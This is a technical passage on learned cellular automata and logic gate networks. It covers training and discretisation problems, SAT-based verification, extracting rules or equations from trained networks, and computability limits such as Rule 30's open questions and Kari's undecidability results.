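Binary states do not fix the meaning of the hidden channels either. A rule with two hidden bits, h and k, could be rewritten to store h and m = h XOR k instead, because h XOR m gives back k. This change cannot be made with a matrix, but it takes only a few extra XOR gates. The recoding at least shows up as a longer circuit, whereas mixing the channels of a standard NCA leaves the network the same size.

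### Why good circuits are hard to find

Miotti and colleagues say that larger and more complex tasks remain difficult, mainly because training is numerically unstable and needs a lot of tuning. Depth is a likely cause. For any pair of input bits, eight of the 16 gates return 1. A gate that gives all 16 types the same probability therefore outputs ½ whatever its inputs are, and no error signal can pass back through it. Training normally starts from random probabilities, so some of the signal gets through, but it tends to shrink at each layer. The checkerboard rule has 19 layers of gates and runs for 20 steps, so the signal must pass back through 380 layers.

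Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, trace the problem to the 16 numbers stored for each gate. Their version stores four and needs 8.5 times fewer training steps. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, tried a different remedy on a related design that also learns its wiring. They first trained a conventional neural network and then used its outputs as an additional target for the logic network. On 20 tabular datasets, this improved accuracy by varying amounts, up to 15%. Because the logic network is a new model rather than a translation of the neural network into gates, the two can disagree, and verifying the logic network doesn't verify the neural network.

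A second difficulty is the gap between the soft circuit that training improves and the fixed circuit that people use. This gap is much larger on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of photographs, than on MNIST. Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, report that fixing the gates can reduce accuracy by 3% and that almost half of the network goes unused. During training, they add random noise to each gate's 16 scores and have the gate act as whichever type then scores highest. They use the soft version only to calculate the gradients. This method closed 98% of the gap and left no gates unused.

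Even when training has nearly settled the type of every gate, the small remaining uncertainties can add up. Suppose a 0 travels through 100 gates, each of which is 99% a pass-through and 1% a constant 1. Each soft gate moves the value 1% of the remaining distance towards 1, so the last one outputs 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. After we fix each gate to its most probable type, all 100 are pass-throughs and the output is 0. A cellular automaton can produce the same effect with one such gate if the cell feeds the gate's output back into it for 100 steps.

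Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, proved more generally that choosing the most likely gates can give a circuit that is worse than the best available one by a fixed amount, even if the soft network is the best possible and every gate is as close to certain as we like. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a gate's uncertainty was a poor predictor of how much fixing that gate to a single choice would change the loss. An estimate based on the gradient of the loss was much better.

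A check of the finished circuit, such as the 512 tests for Life, is still valid because it runs on the fixed gates. The gap matters for anyone who relies on the training loss, or who tests the soft circuit and deploys the fixed one.

### Simplifying a circuit

A trained circuit usually contains unnecessary gates. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (2026) gives a simple procedure for removing them, which starts at the output gates and works backwards. When it reaches a gate that always returns the same bit, it replaces the gate with that constant. When it reaches a pass-through or a NOT gate, it connects that gate's input directly to the downstream gate and adjusts the downstream gate for any negation. It keeps every other gate and moves on to that gate's two inputs. Gates that it never reaches can't affect the output, so the procedure removes them.

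This leaves the circuit's function unchanged, but it misses less obvious redundancy, such as two different groups of gates that always give the same output. *Scalable Interconnect Learning in Boolean Networks* (2025) describes a search for such duplicates, which removed almost nothing from networks that had learned only the wiring of their first layer. Many learned gates may therefore be necessary to the method a circuit uses, even if a very different circuit could compute the same function with far fewer. This could be true of the 336 gates for Life.

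*Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification* (2025) extracts the learned rules as formulas and simplifies them with SymPy, a symbolic algebra library.

More drastic methods remove gates that seem to matter little on a set of examples. *Scalable Interconnect Learning in Boolean Networks* used one such method to cut a 9,000-gate network to about half its size, and the result was as accurate as a network of that smaller size trained from scratch. But the smaller circuit computes a different function, so proofs about the original don't apply to it.

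### Checking a circuit with a SAT solver

A SAT solver is a program that takes a formula with true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. The formula consists of clauses that must all hold, and each clause lists alternatives of which at least one must hold. *On Structure-Aware SAT Solving* (2026) gives the clauses for an AND gate with inputs x₁ and x₂ and output x₃:

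(¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃)

Here ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The first clause rules out an output of 0 when both inputs are 1. The other two rule out an output of 1 when either input is 0. If we write clauses like these for every gate and join them with ∧ into one formula, its solutions are exactly the ways the circuit can behave.

To check whether two circuits are equivalent, we give them the same inputs and connect their outputs to an XOR gate. The solver then searches for an input that makes the XOR gate return 1. If none exists, the circuits are equivalent. *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (2025) describes how engineers use this construction, called a miter, to compare chip designs. The same check could confirm that the five-gate checkerboard circuit matches the original without testing all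 5 × 10²¹ neighbourhoods.

Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, used a SAT solver to check logic gate networks for fairness. The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates and classified people using records such as income, credit or criminal history. Each class has its own block of gates in the last layer, and the network predicts the class whose block outputs the most 1s. Its confidence is that class's share of all the 1s.

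The researchers considered two people whose records differ only in, say, ethnicity, and asked whether the network could classify one with confidence above a certain threshold and put the other in a different class. The formula contains two copies of the network, one for each person. They repeated the question with different thresholds and found the lowest one at which the solver could rule out any such pair.

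With a limit of eight hours per model, the search succeeded for all models on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, German Credit, it ran out of time for nearly all models with more than 100 gates per layer. Yet the solver answered each question about a COMPAS model with 300 gates per layer in under ten seconds, so the number of gates predicts the difficulty poorly. Adding gates to the output layer slowed the solver much more than adding them to earlier layers, and the number and encoding of the input features also seemed to matter.

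Some proofs of this kind hold trivially because the requirement never applies. In a related test of whether small changes to a record could alter its class, some thresholds were so high that no possible record reached them, so the network could not break the requirement. Kresse and colleagues looked for such cases by having the solver search for a record that reached the threshold.

One update of one cell in the lizard rule uses 577 active gates, which is within the range of sizes in this study. A whole run is much larger, because the formula needs a copy of the circuit for every cell at every step. On their training grids, the checkerboard rule would take 5 × 256 × 20 = 25,600 gates, and the lizard rule 577 × 400 × 12, or about 2.8 million. A solver would have to consider every random start for the checkerboard, but the lizard has only one starting configuration, so a single run is enough.

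### Circuits that run in a loop

A circuit can pass every test for a single step and still lead to a failure later. For example, a car approaching an obstacle too fast to brake in time has not crashed yet, but every available action now leads to a crash. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, studied learned circuits that control a simulated vehicle or spacecraft. The circuit outputs an action, which changes the vehicle's state, and the new state is the circuit's next input.

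They tested one car controller in 1,000 sampled runs and saw no unsafe behaviour. Then they tried to prove it safe with reachability analysis, which follows whole sets of possible states instead of single runs. To keep the calculation manageable, the analysis encloses each set in a box that may be larger than the set. If the boxes never touch an unsafe state, the controller is safe. A box touched one after three steps. The cause could have been a rare failure that the 1,000 runs had missed, or the extra space in the boxes.

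Kresse and colleagues repaired the controller without deciding between the two. The controller's inputs fall into a finite number of regions, and it takes a single action in each. Changing the action in 39 regions was enough for the proof to succeed. The repair, which took 42 seconds, is a small circuit that leaves behaviour in all other regions unchanged. Such an exact local change would be hard to make by retraining, which can alter behaviour everywhere.

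In another task, where a car has to keep its distance from the one ahead, Kresse and colleagues repaired five controllers and proved all of them safe for unlimited time. They could prove this because the set of reachable states eventually stopped growing. But these systems have only a few state variables, and the researchers name larger systems as the main challenge. A 16×16 grid with eight bits per cell has 2,048 state variables.

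Checking each gate separately is enough to prove some properties of a whole circuit. *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate* (2026) describes circuits that monitor a system over time using three values: true, false and unknown. In standard three-valued logic, making an input of an AND, OR or NOT gate unknown can make its output unknown, but can never turn true into false or false into true. Any circuit built from gates with this property also has it, however many steps it runs. Missing data can therefore change such a monitor's output to unknown but can't switch it between true and false, although the output may have been wrong even with complete data.

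## Extracting a formula or rule table from a trained network

Someone who already has a trained network can't start again with logic gates, so they have to translate the network into symbols. Someone who only has recordings of the grid has to find a rule that explains them.

### Listing every neighbourhood

When cells have a finite number of states, we can build the rule table by giving the network every possible neighbourhood and rounding each output to the nearest state. With M states per cell and D cells in the neighbourhood, the table has Mᴰ rows (Gilpin).

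| What each cell holds | Cells in the neighbourhood | Rows in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 2 states | 3 | 8 |
| 2 states | 9 | 512 |
| 3 states | 9 | 19,683 |
| 10 states | 9 | 1 billion |
| 256 states | 9 | about 5 × 10²¹ |
| 16 channels with 256 levels each | 9 | about 6 × 10³⁴⁶ |

At a million queries a second, testing a network on every possible nine-cell neighborhood would take about 17 minutes with ten states per cell and about 150 million years with 256. The networks in *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata* read the nine cells directly, so a memory rule with a single two-valued channel has a table of 512 bits.

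A finished table makes it easier to find a shorter statement of the rule. For Life, we can group the 512 rows by the state of the central cell and the number of live neighbours. All the rows in each of the 18 groups have the same output, so 18 rows are enough to state the rule. The same procedure works for the learned 336-gate circuit.

A standard NCA has no finite rule table because its channels hold real numbers. Trying only ten values for each of the network's 48 inputs would take 10⁴⁸ queries and miss all the values in between. The network still has an exact finite description. Each of its 128 units is either on or off, and as long as the same units stay on, the change to each channel is a weighted sum of the 48 inputs. However, 128 units can divide the space of inputs into as many as 10³⁶ regions, each with its own sums.

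### Reading a formula off the weights

We can turn a two-state rule table into a Boolean formula by writing an AND for each row whose output is 1 and joining these with ORs. For more than two states, Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Cellular Automata, Many-Valued Logic, and Deep Neural Networks*, know of no systematic way to get from a table to a formula. They instead extract the formula from the weights of a trained network, using Łukasiewicz logic, which is many-valued.

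In Łukasiewicz logic, a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. The basic operations are:

x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y)

x ⊙ y = max(0, x + y − 1)

¬x = 1 − x

When x and y are 0 or 1, these are the ordinary OR, AND and NOT. For values in between, they behave differently. For example, ½ ⊕ ½ = 1 and ½ ⊙ ½ = 0.

Robert McNaughton proved that such formulas can express exactly the continuous functions with values from 0 to 1 that consist of linear pieces with integer coefficients. The logic suits a network of ReLU units, like that of a standard NCA, because such a network also computes a continuous function made of linear pieces.

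To apply the logic to an automaton with k states, Zhang and Bölcskei number the states 0, 1/(k − 1), 2/(k − 1) and so on up to 1, then connect the table's entries with linear pieces. Some pieces need fractions. For example, if a four-state rule sends 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 to 0, ⅓, 1 and 0, the middle piece is 2x − ⅓. To express these fractions, they add an operation that divides a value by a whole number, and they prove that formulas in this extended logic can express every rule table.

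Let σ(z) be z cut off below at 0 and above at 1. The extraction has three steps:

- Replace each ReLU unit with cut-off units, using relu(z) = σ(z) + σ(z − 1) + σ(z − 2) and so on, with enough terms to cover the largest value z can take.
- Remove the inputs from each unit one at a time, using σ(g + x) = (σ(g) ⊕ x) ⊙ σ(g + 1), where g is the rest of the sum. For an input with a negative weight, first use σ(z) = ¬σ(1 − z) to reverse the sign.
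- Substitute the formulas for one layer into those for the next.

Zhang and Bölcskei give a network for Rule 30, one of the 256 elementary cellular automata. In these, the cells form a single row, have two states and read only themselves and the cells on either side. With l, c and r for the left, central and right cells, the network computes:

h₁ = relu(l − c − r)

h₂ = relu(r − l)

h₃ = relu(c − l)

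next state = relu(h₁ + h₂ + h₃) − relu(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 1)

None of the three sums inside h₁, h₂ and h₃ can exceed 1, so relu and σ agree on them. For h₂, we take g = −l. Then σ(−l) is 0 and σ(1 − l) is ¬l, so h₂ = (0 ⊕ r) ⊙ ¬l = r ⊙ ¬l. In the same way, h₃ = c ⊙ ¬l and h₁ = l ⊙ ¬c ⊙ ¬r. The last line of the network adds the three values and cuts the sum off at 1, which is h₁ ⊕ h₂ ⊕ h₃. The whole formula is:

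(l ⊙ ¬c ⊙ ¬r) ⊕ (r ⊙ ¬l) ⊕ (c ⊙ ¬l)

A cell will be live if the left cell is live and the other two are dead, or if the left cell is dead and at least one of the others is live. This rule is l XOR (c OR r).

The method can also reduce larger tables to very short formulas. For one three-state rule, Zhang and Bölcskei's software returned x ⊕ y ⊕ z in place of a 27-row table. But a single unit that computes σ(x − 2y + ½) becomes a formula in which x, y and ½ each appear three times, because removing an input turns one expression into two.

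The method assumes that the network returns the correct state for every neighbourhood, so the training data must contain every neighbourhood. The user must also know the states and which cells belong to the neighbourhood. The weights must be integers and the offsets multiples of 1/(k − 1). Ordinary training doesn't produce such weights, and rounding the trained weights can change the rule.

Training a network toward integer weights is an unreliable way to recover even a small formula. In *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, Leandro (2026) tried to recover two known formulas with three inputs each, as in an elementary cellular automaton's rule. One training method found the exact formula in 1 of 10 runs for the first and 5 of 10 for the second. Two other methods always reached integer weights, but the resulting networks often computed the wrong function. In all ten runs on the second formula,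 one of these methods produced a network that returned zero for every input.

Even a network that reproduces a rule perfectly does not determine a single formula. Zhang and Bölcskei describe a three-state rule with two inputs whose output is 1 when both inputs are ½ and 0 otherwise. They extracted two formulas that agree on all nine rows of the table, but for the inputs ½ and ⅓, one gives ⅔ and the other gives 1. The difference has no effect in a three-state automaton, where no cell holds ⅓, but the same ambiguity would matter in an NCA with continuous values.

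Some logic gate networks also accept values other than bits. Suh and Jha's networks learn a threshold for each continuous input and keep only which side of it the input is on. *A Framework Based on Graph Cellular Automata for Similarity Evaluation* instead uses gates that add, subtract or take the larger or smaller of two real numbers. The researchers found it hard to explain in closed form why the best learned rules worked. A simple formula that subtracts the average of a node's neighbours from the node's own value did almost as well, with a clustering score of 0.90 for the street networks of 50 cities, compared with an average of 0.93 for the learned rules.

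### An NCA as a reaction-diffusion equation

For a rule with continuous values, a differential equation may be a more natural description than logic. Richardson, Antal and colleagues (2023), in *Learning spatio-temporal patterns with Neural Cellular Automata*, start from a general equation for quantities that vary over space and time:

∂x/∂t = F(x, ∇x, ∇²x)

Here x is the list of quantities at a point, and ∇x contains their slopes. The Laplacian, ∇²x, compares each value with those around it and is positive where the surrounding values are higher. In a reaction-diffusion equation, the Laplacian terms describe how substances spread, and the other terms how they react.

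To simulate the equation on a grid, we replace the slopes and the Laplacian with differences between neighbouring cells and move forward in steps of length h:

x′ = x + h · F(x, ∇x, ∇²x)

This is the NCA update without its masks. The filters calculate the differences and the network calculates h · F. The standard NCA has filters for slopes but none for the Laplacian, so it can't compute diffusion in a single update. Its abrupt living mask also has no counterpart in a smooth equation.

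Richardson and colleagues gave their NCA a Laplacian filter and trained it on a simulation of the Gray-Scott equations, which describe two reacting chemicals, A and B:

∂A/∂t = D_A ∇²A − AB² + α(1 − A)

∂B/∂t = D_B ∇²B + AB² − (γ + α)B

With the values the researchers chose for the four constants, the chemicals form a maze-like pattern. The NCA had two visible channels, for A and B, and six hidden ones. The researchers trained it on 1,024 simulation steps on a 64×64 grid, then ran it for 2,048 steps from a starting state not used in training. Its patterns resembled those of the equations. Training worked best when it compared the NCA with the simulation at longer intervals, such as every 32 steps. Comparing them more often led to more unstable rules.

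The NCA also tolerated up to about 20% noise in the training data. Between 20% and 50%, it formed patterns that looked plausible but were wrong. A realistic pattern is therefore weak evidence that a learned rule matches the rule that generated the data.

Richardson and colleagues recovered the equations' behaviour but not the equations themselves. No weight in the network corresponds to AB², because a ReLU network can only approximate that product with linear pieces. They suggested extracting a concise equation as future work.

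They also trained an NCA on a task with no known equation: turning a picture of a space invader into a microbe and then into a rooster. Training from different random weights produced different rules that gave the same visible behaviour, and these rules differed in more than the order of their hidden channels.

### Fitting a short equation

Richardson and colleagues proposed using SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics. The user lists candidate terms, such as A, AB² and ∇²A, and SINDy looks for the weighted sum that best matches the observed rates of change. A common version then removes terms with small weights and refits the rest, repeating until only a few remain.

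Suppose the library for the Gray-Scott equations contains a constant and all products of up to three factors from A, B, ∇²A and ∇²B. Of these 35 terms, the correct equation for A uses four and the correct equation for B uses three. *From inverse problems to neural operators* (2026) explains that SINDy assumes the true equation is a combination of terms in the library. If the library lacked AB², any equation SINDy returned would be wrong.

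*Data-Driven Discovery of Emergent Dynamics in Reaction-Diffusion Systems* (2025) comes close to extracting an equation from a neural cellular automaton. The researchers trained the automata on reaction-diffusion data and ran SINDy on their outputs, using polynomial terms for the reactions and a Laplacian term for diffusion. Each cell held only two numbers, and the network read the cell and its four neighbours.

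SINDy can fail even on equations as simple as these. In *Balance-Guided Sparse Identification of Multiscale Nonlinear PDEs with Small-coefficient Terms* (2026), the standard version could not identify a two-dimensional reaction-diffusion system with weak diffusion, but a modified version could. Results also depend on the library and the rule for removing terms. *FoundPDE* (2026) reports that one combination succeeded on only 17 of 80 simulated runs, even without noise.

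A standard NCA would be much harder. A library with a constant and all products of up to three of its 48 inputs has 20,825 terms for each of the 16 channels. The right equation may also look complicated only because of how the rule stores its information. Mixing the 12 hidden channels can turn a product of two of them into a sum of 78 terms without changing the picture, so SINDy would find a short equation for one form of the rule and a long one for another.

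Nobody seems to have distilled a standard growing NCA into a short formula, and for a picture such as the lizard, one may not exist. The rule, the seed and the number of steps together determine the picture, so they must contain all the information needed to draw it. The Gray-Scott patterns are different because we know a short formula produces them.

### When the data do not fix the rule

Gilpin points out that no network can learn an arbitrary rule without seeing all of its neighbourhoods, because a missing entry in the rule table can't be inferred from the others. Each of Gilpin's training batches had 500 random 10×10 grids, which contained about 50,000 neighbourhoods, an average of nearly 100 examples for each of the 512 possible ones.

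Recordings of organised behaviour cover much less of the rule table. When a glider crosses an empty grid, each of its four shapes gives 22 cells at least one live cell in their neighbourhood. Counting the empty neighbourhood as well, we see at most 4 × 22 + 1 = 89 of the 512 entries, however long we watch. At least 423 entries remain undetermined, so more than 10¹²⁷ rules produce the same glider. These rules may behave differently as soon as the glider meets another pattern.

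If the network itself will run the grid, its output for a neighbourhood missing from the training data is part of its rule, and we can find that output by running the network on the neighbourhood. If we want the rule behind the recordings, that output is only a guess. *Inductive Inference of Cellular Automata* (2026) describes an algorithm that builds a cellular automaton compatible with given samples or reports that none exists. But a compatible automaton is not necessarily the one that produced the samples.

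Recording only part of the grid loses more information. *The program is still there* (2026) describes a search for short programs that reproduce the central column of each elementary cellular automaton. The 256 rules produce only 35 different columns, so a column alone usually can't identify the rule. The search used the first 375 steps and tested the programs on the next 125 steps. For 244 rules, it found a program that also predicted those steps. For Rules 167 and 181, it found a program that compressed the data but failed to predict them.

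We can sometimes work out a rule-table entry that nobody observed directly. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) hid the outputs of certain neighbourhoods throughout training, but a wrong guess for a hidden cell could still cause errors in visible cells at later steps. Under Rule 150, for example, a cell becomes live if an odd number of the three cells in its neighbourhood are live. Changing any one of them changes the result, so if we know the result and the other two cells, we can work out the hidden one. This only helps with neighbourhoods that actually occur.

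Unrecorded variables cause a similar problem when fitting equations. SINDy and other common tools return a single best equation even if several fit the data equally well. *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* (2026) presents a method that can report this ambiguity. With half of the variables hidden, the method flagged 91.3% of the systems whose equations could not be determined from the data.

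### Testing a proposed extraction

If a table matches a discrete network on every row, the two will agree in every run with the same edges and update order, so we need no further tests. A formula for a continuous rule needs testing on single steps, on long runs and after disturbances.

To test the formula on single steps, we can collect configurations from runs of the original NCA, including damaged ones, and compare the next states that the network and the formula produce. The comparison should cover all 16 channels, because an error in a hidden channel may not affect the picture until later. Small errors matter too, because an error that grows by 1% per step is about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps.

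A long run tests whether such errors build up. We start both rules from the same configuration, feed each rule's output back into it and use the same random masks for both. Grattarola, Livi and Alippi (2021), in *Learning Graph Cellular Automata*, ran a similar test on a network trained to copy a known rule on an irregular grid of 1,000 cells. They ran the network by itself for 1,000 steps and compared two measures of disorder with those of the true rule. During training, the network quickly became almost perfect at predicting single steps, but took longer to match the true rule's disorder exactly. Such statistics are also useful for chaotic rules, because even a very good formula will soon predict different cell states from the original rule.

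The last test is to disturb the grid in the same way under both rules, for instance by erasing part of the picture, and see whether they respond alike. Richardson and colleagues searched for the smallest change to the starting image, a space invader, that would destroy the final rooster. They found changes that destroyed the rooster even though the starting image still looked much like the original. An accurate formula for their NCA would have to fail on those altered images too.

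## What a fully known rule does not settle

We know a local rule completely if we have its whole rule table or a formula that matches the table on every row. For some rules, we can then calculate the distant future of the grid with little effort. For others, nobody knows a method much better than running the rule.

### Rule 90 and Rule 30

Rule 90 and Rule 30 are both elementary cellular automata, so each has a rule table with only eight entries. Under Rule 90, a cell's next state is the XOR of its two neighbours. Take five cells in a row with values a, b, c, d and e. After one step, the middle cell's neighbours hold a XOR c and c XOR e. After two steps, the middle cell holds the XOR of those two values, which is a XOR e because the two c's cancel.

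Two steps of Rule 90 therefore have the same effect as one step with neighbours twice as far away. By the same argument, after 2ᵏ steps a cell is the XOR of the starting values of the two cells 2ᵏ places away. We can cover 1,000 steps in jumps of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8. Each jump doubles the number of cells involved, so the answer is the XOR of 2⁶ = 64 cells in the starting row. Running the rule one step at a time would take 1,000² = 1,000,000 cell updates.

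Rule 30 is l XOR (c OR r), or l + c + r + cr in arithmetic modulo 2. Wolfram (2019) points out in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that without the term cr it would be Rule 150, which has a complete algebraic theory. For example, if Rule 150 starts from a single live cell in row 1, the cell beside the centre in row n is live exactly when n, in binary, ends in an odd number of zeros.

Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the centre column of Rule 30. Wolfram offered $30,000 for the answers to three questions about this column when the rule starts from a single live cell:

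- Does it stay non-periodic forever?
- Do 0 and 1 occur equally often in the long run?
- Does computing its nth cell take an effort at least proportional to n?

An amateur research project's page, Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, listed all three as open in October 2026.

The numerical evidence suggests that the column behaves like a series of coin tosses. It does not become periodic in the first billion steps, and 500,025,038 of its first billion cells are live. But such evidence can mislead. Wolfram also shows a four-state rule whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then keeps a single value for at least a million.

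The second question is easy to answer for random starting rows. If every cell starts as a fair coin toss, every cell is live with probability ½ at every later step. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) derives this from a lemma that says XORing a fair bit with any other bit gives a fair bit, even if the two are related. The lemma is false as stated, because a bit XORed with itself is always 0, but the result is still correct. Given any stretch of the next row, we can choose the two rightmost cells of the earlier row freely and then work out the rest from right to left. There are four ways to choose those two cells, so every stretch has exactly four possible predecessors, and a row of fair coin tosses therefore leads to another one. This doesn't help with the prize question, because that question starts from a single live cell rather than a random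 row.

Two proofs have made some progress on the first question. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that two columns of the pattern can't both become periodic. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that no column ever settles on a single value if the starting row has a finite, nonzero number of live cells. Suppose a column stayed at 1. The OR in the rule would then always return 1, so the next state would be l XOR 1, and the column to the left would have to stay at 0. But a column can stay at 0 only if the row is empty or has live cells in every second place, infinitely far to the left.

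The proof depends on the OR in Rule 30, so it does not carry over to Rule 90, where two live cells with a dead cell between them keep the middle column at 0 forever. For Rule 30, it is still an open question whether the column can settle into a repeating pattern of two or more values.

Rule 30 might still have a shortcut like Rule 150's, in which a four-state machine reads the binary digits of n, starting with the last, and returns the value of the cell beside the centre at step n. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that a machine of this kind for Rule 30's centre column would need at least 8,191 states. It doesn't exclude a machine that large or a different method.

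### Rules that can run any program

Researchers call a rule universal if, like Life, it can carry out any computation from a suitable starting configuration. Matthew Cook proved in a 2004 paper that Rule 110, another elementary cellular automaton, is also universal. Under Rule 110, a cell is dead at the next step if it and its right neighbour are both dead, or if all three cells in its neighbourhood are live. Otherwise it is live.

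In Cook's construction, particles move across a repeating background, and their collisions rewrite a string of symbols according to a program. The starting row encodes both the program and its input. Cook's rows repeat forever on both sides, whereas in Life a finite pattern on an empty grid is enough to run a program.

The same eight entries can therefore be used to add two numbers or to search for a counterexample to a conjecture, and nobody can tell which from the entries, just as nobody can tell from a processor's design what software people will run on it. Universality guarantees only that a suitable starting configuration exists for each computation. Wolfram notes that it implies nothing about a particular starting configuration or about how long a computation will take. Nobody knows whether Rule 30 is universal.

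A learned rule can be universal even if nobody intended it to be. The 336-gate circuit that Miotti and colleagues trained on single steps of Life reproduces all 512 entries of the rule table, so it can run every program that Life can.

Béna, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *A Path to Universal Neural Cellular Automata*, tried to train an NCA for general computation. Each cell has a state that changes during a run and a fixed list of numbers that the researchers call hardware. The network has several parallel pathways, and the hardware determines how much each one contributes:

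α = softmax(I · W / T)

ΔS = Σₕ αₕVₕ

Here, I is the cell's hardware, W is a learned matrix, and T is a constant that controls how strongly the weights α favour a single pathway. Vₕ is the output of pathway h, and ΔS is the change in the cell's state. Cells with different hardware can behave differently even though all cells run the same rule.

Béna and colleagues trained the rule to copy, multiply, transpose and rotate matrices laid out on the grid. In one version, the hardware consists of three learned components that mark the input cells, the output cells and the task. Changing the task component changes what the grid does without changing the rule's weights. The researchers also combined the components in new ways, for example to copy a matrix into every corner of a grid larger than those used in training.

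They then used the NCA to run another neural network, a simple classifier of MNIST digits that multiplies each image by one matrix of weights. The NCA could multiply only 8×8 matrices, so they split the calculation into blocks and added up the results outside the grid. The original classifier was right about 84% of the time, but the NCA's version was right only about 60% of the time because small errors built up over the block multiplications.

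Béna and colleagues call their work a first step and do not prove that their rule is universal. Long computations are harder with continuous values because a small error can grow. In Life a cell is either live or dead, so an exact simulation has no such errors.

### Questions that no algorithm can answer

Universality makes some questions about a grid's future undecidable. The argument begins with the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose an algorithm H always did this correctly. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. D runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When we give D its own text, H's output is wrong, so H can't exist.

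In Life, we can build a pattern that runs any chosen program and sends a glider towards a marked cell if the program stops. If an algorithm could tell, for every starting pattern, whether a marked cell ever becomes live, it would solve the halting problem. So no such algorithm exists, even though the rule of Life is completely known.

That result concerns one rule and all its finite starting patterns. The mathematician Jarkko Kari proved several results about algorithms that take a rule as input and must answer a question about all of its configurations. These results apply to infinite grids and deterministic rules with any finite number of states.

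Kari proved in 1992 that nilpotency is undecidable for one-dimensional rules. A rule is nilpotent if every configuration leads to the same uniform configuration, such as an empty grid, within some fixed number of steps. A rule can erase every finite block of live cells without being nilpotent. For example, if a cell is live only when it and both its neighbours were live at the previous step, every finite block shrinks and disappears, but a row of only live cells never changes.

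Kari's proof uses square tiles with coloured edges. Robert Berger had proved in 1966 that no algorithm can decide, for every finite set of tile types, whether copies of them can cover the infinite plane so that touching edges always match. Kari showed that this remains true for sets in which the tiles to the left and above leave at most one choice for the next tile. He then turned each such set into a cellular automaton in which a cell's state is either a tile or an error. Each update fills in the next diagonal of the tiling, and a cell switches to the error state if no tile fits or if a cell in its neighbourhood is already in error.

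If the tiles can cover the plane, some starting row never produces an error. If they can't, they can only cover squares up to a certain size, so every cell is in the error state after a bounded number of steps. The automaton is therefore nilpotent exactly when the tiles can't cover the plane, and an algorithm that decides nilpotency would solve the tiling problem.

We can still confirm that a particular rule is nilpotent. For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, we check every block of cells large enough to determine one cell after n steps. If the rule is nilpotent, we eventually reach an n for which all the blocks give the same state. If it isn't, the search never ends, and no algorithm can recognise every rule that isn't nilpotent.

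A rule is reversible if every configuration has exactly one predecessor, in which case another cellular automaton can run it backwards. Kari proved that reversibility is undecidable for two-dimensional rules, as is surjectivity, which requires every configuration to have at least one predecessor. In 1972, Serafino Amoroso and Yale Patt found algorithms that decide both properties for one-dimensional rules.

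Kari's broadest result, from 1994, concerns a rule's limit set, which contains the configurations that can still appear no matter how many steps have passed. Kari proved that if some limit sets have a property and others don't, no algorithm can tell for every rule whether its limit set has that property, even in one dimension. For example, no algorithm can tell for every rule whether live cells can still occur arbitrarily late. The result covers only properties of the limit set, not how quickly the grid reaches it.

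| Question | Rules | Grid | Can an algorithm always answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will this finite pattern ever make a marked cell live? | Life | Infinite | No |
| Is this rule nilpotent? | All one-dimensional rules | Infinite | No |
| Is this rule reversible? | All one-dimensional rules | Infinite | Yes |
| Is this rule reversible? | All two-dimensional rules | Infinite | No |
| Can live cells still occur arbitrarily late? | All one-dimensional rules | Infinite | No |
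| What can happen within n steps? | All rules | Infinite | Yes, for any fixed n |
| Any of these | All rules | One finite grid | Yes, but it may take too long |

A question about one cell over a fixed number of steps is always decidable because only a finite block of starting cells can affect the answer.

### Finite grids

NCAs run on finite grids, and computers store each channel with a finite number of bits. If each of the 16 channels has 32 bits, a cell has 512 bits, and a grid of 40×40 cells has 2⁸¹⁹²⁰⁰ possible configurations, a number with 246,604 digits.

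Under a deterministic rule, a finite grid must eventually repeat its configurations, so in principle we could answer any question about the rule on that grid by following every starting configuration until it repeats. But even a single run can take a long time to repeat. For Rule 30 on a ring of n cells, Wolfram found that the period grows roughly as 2⁰·⁶³ⁿ, which is about 39 million steps for 40 cells.

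Finding one cell's state after t steps is easier. Direct simulation takes about t² cell updates in one dimension and a number proportional to t³ in two. The problem is therefore in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that this prediction problem is P-complete for Rule 110. This means we can efficiently translate any problem in P into a question about what Rule 110 will do. Cook's original construction did not establish this, because it could make a translated computation exponentially longer. If many processors working together could always predict Rule 110 in time that grows only as a power of log t, they could solve every problem in P about as quickly, which most computer scientists doubt is possible. But P-completeness doesn't rule out smaller savings, such as reducing the total work from t² to t.

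Working backwards can be much harder. Someone checking a rule may want to know whether any starting configuration leads to a certain bad pattern. We can test one candidate by running the rule, but n two-state cells have 2ⁿ possible starting configurations. Condrey cites Frederic Green's 1987 proof that, for one rule in which cells read only their nearest neighbours, deciding whether a block of K cells has a predecessor K steps earlier is NP-complete. This means no algorithm can always decide it in polynomial time unless P = NP. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* still described P versus NP as unsolved on 28 November 2026.

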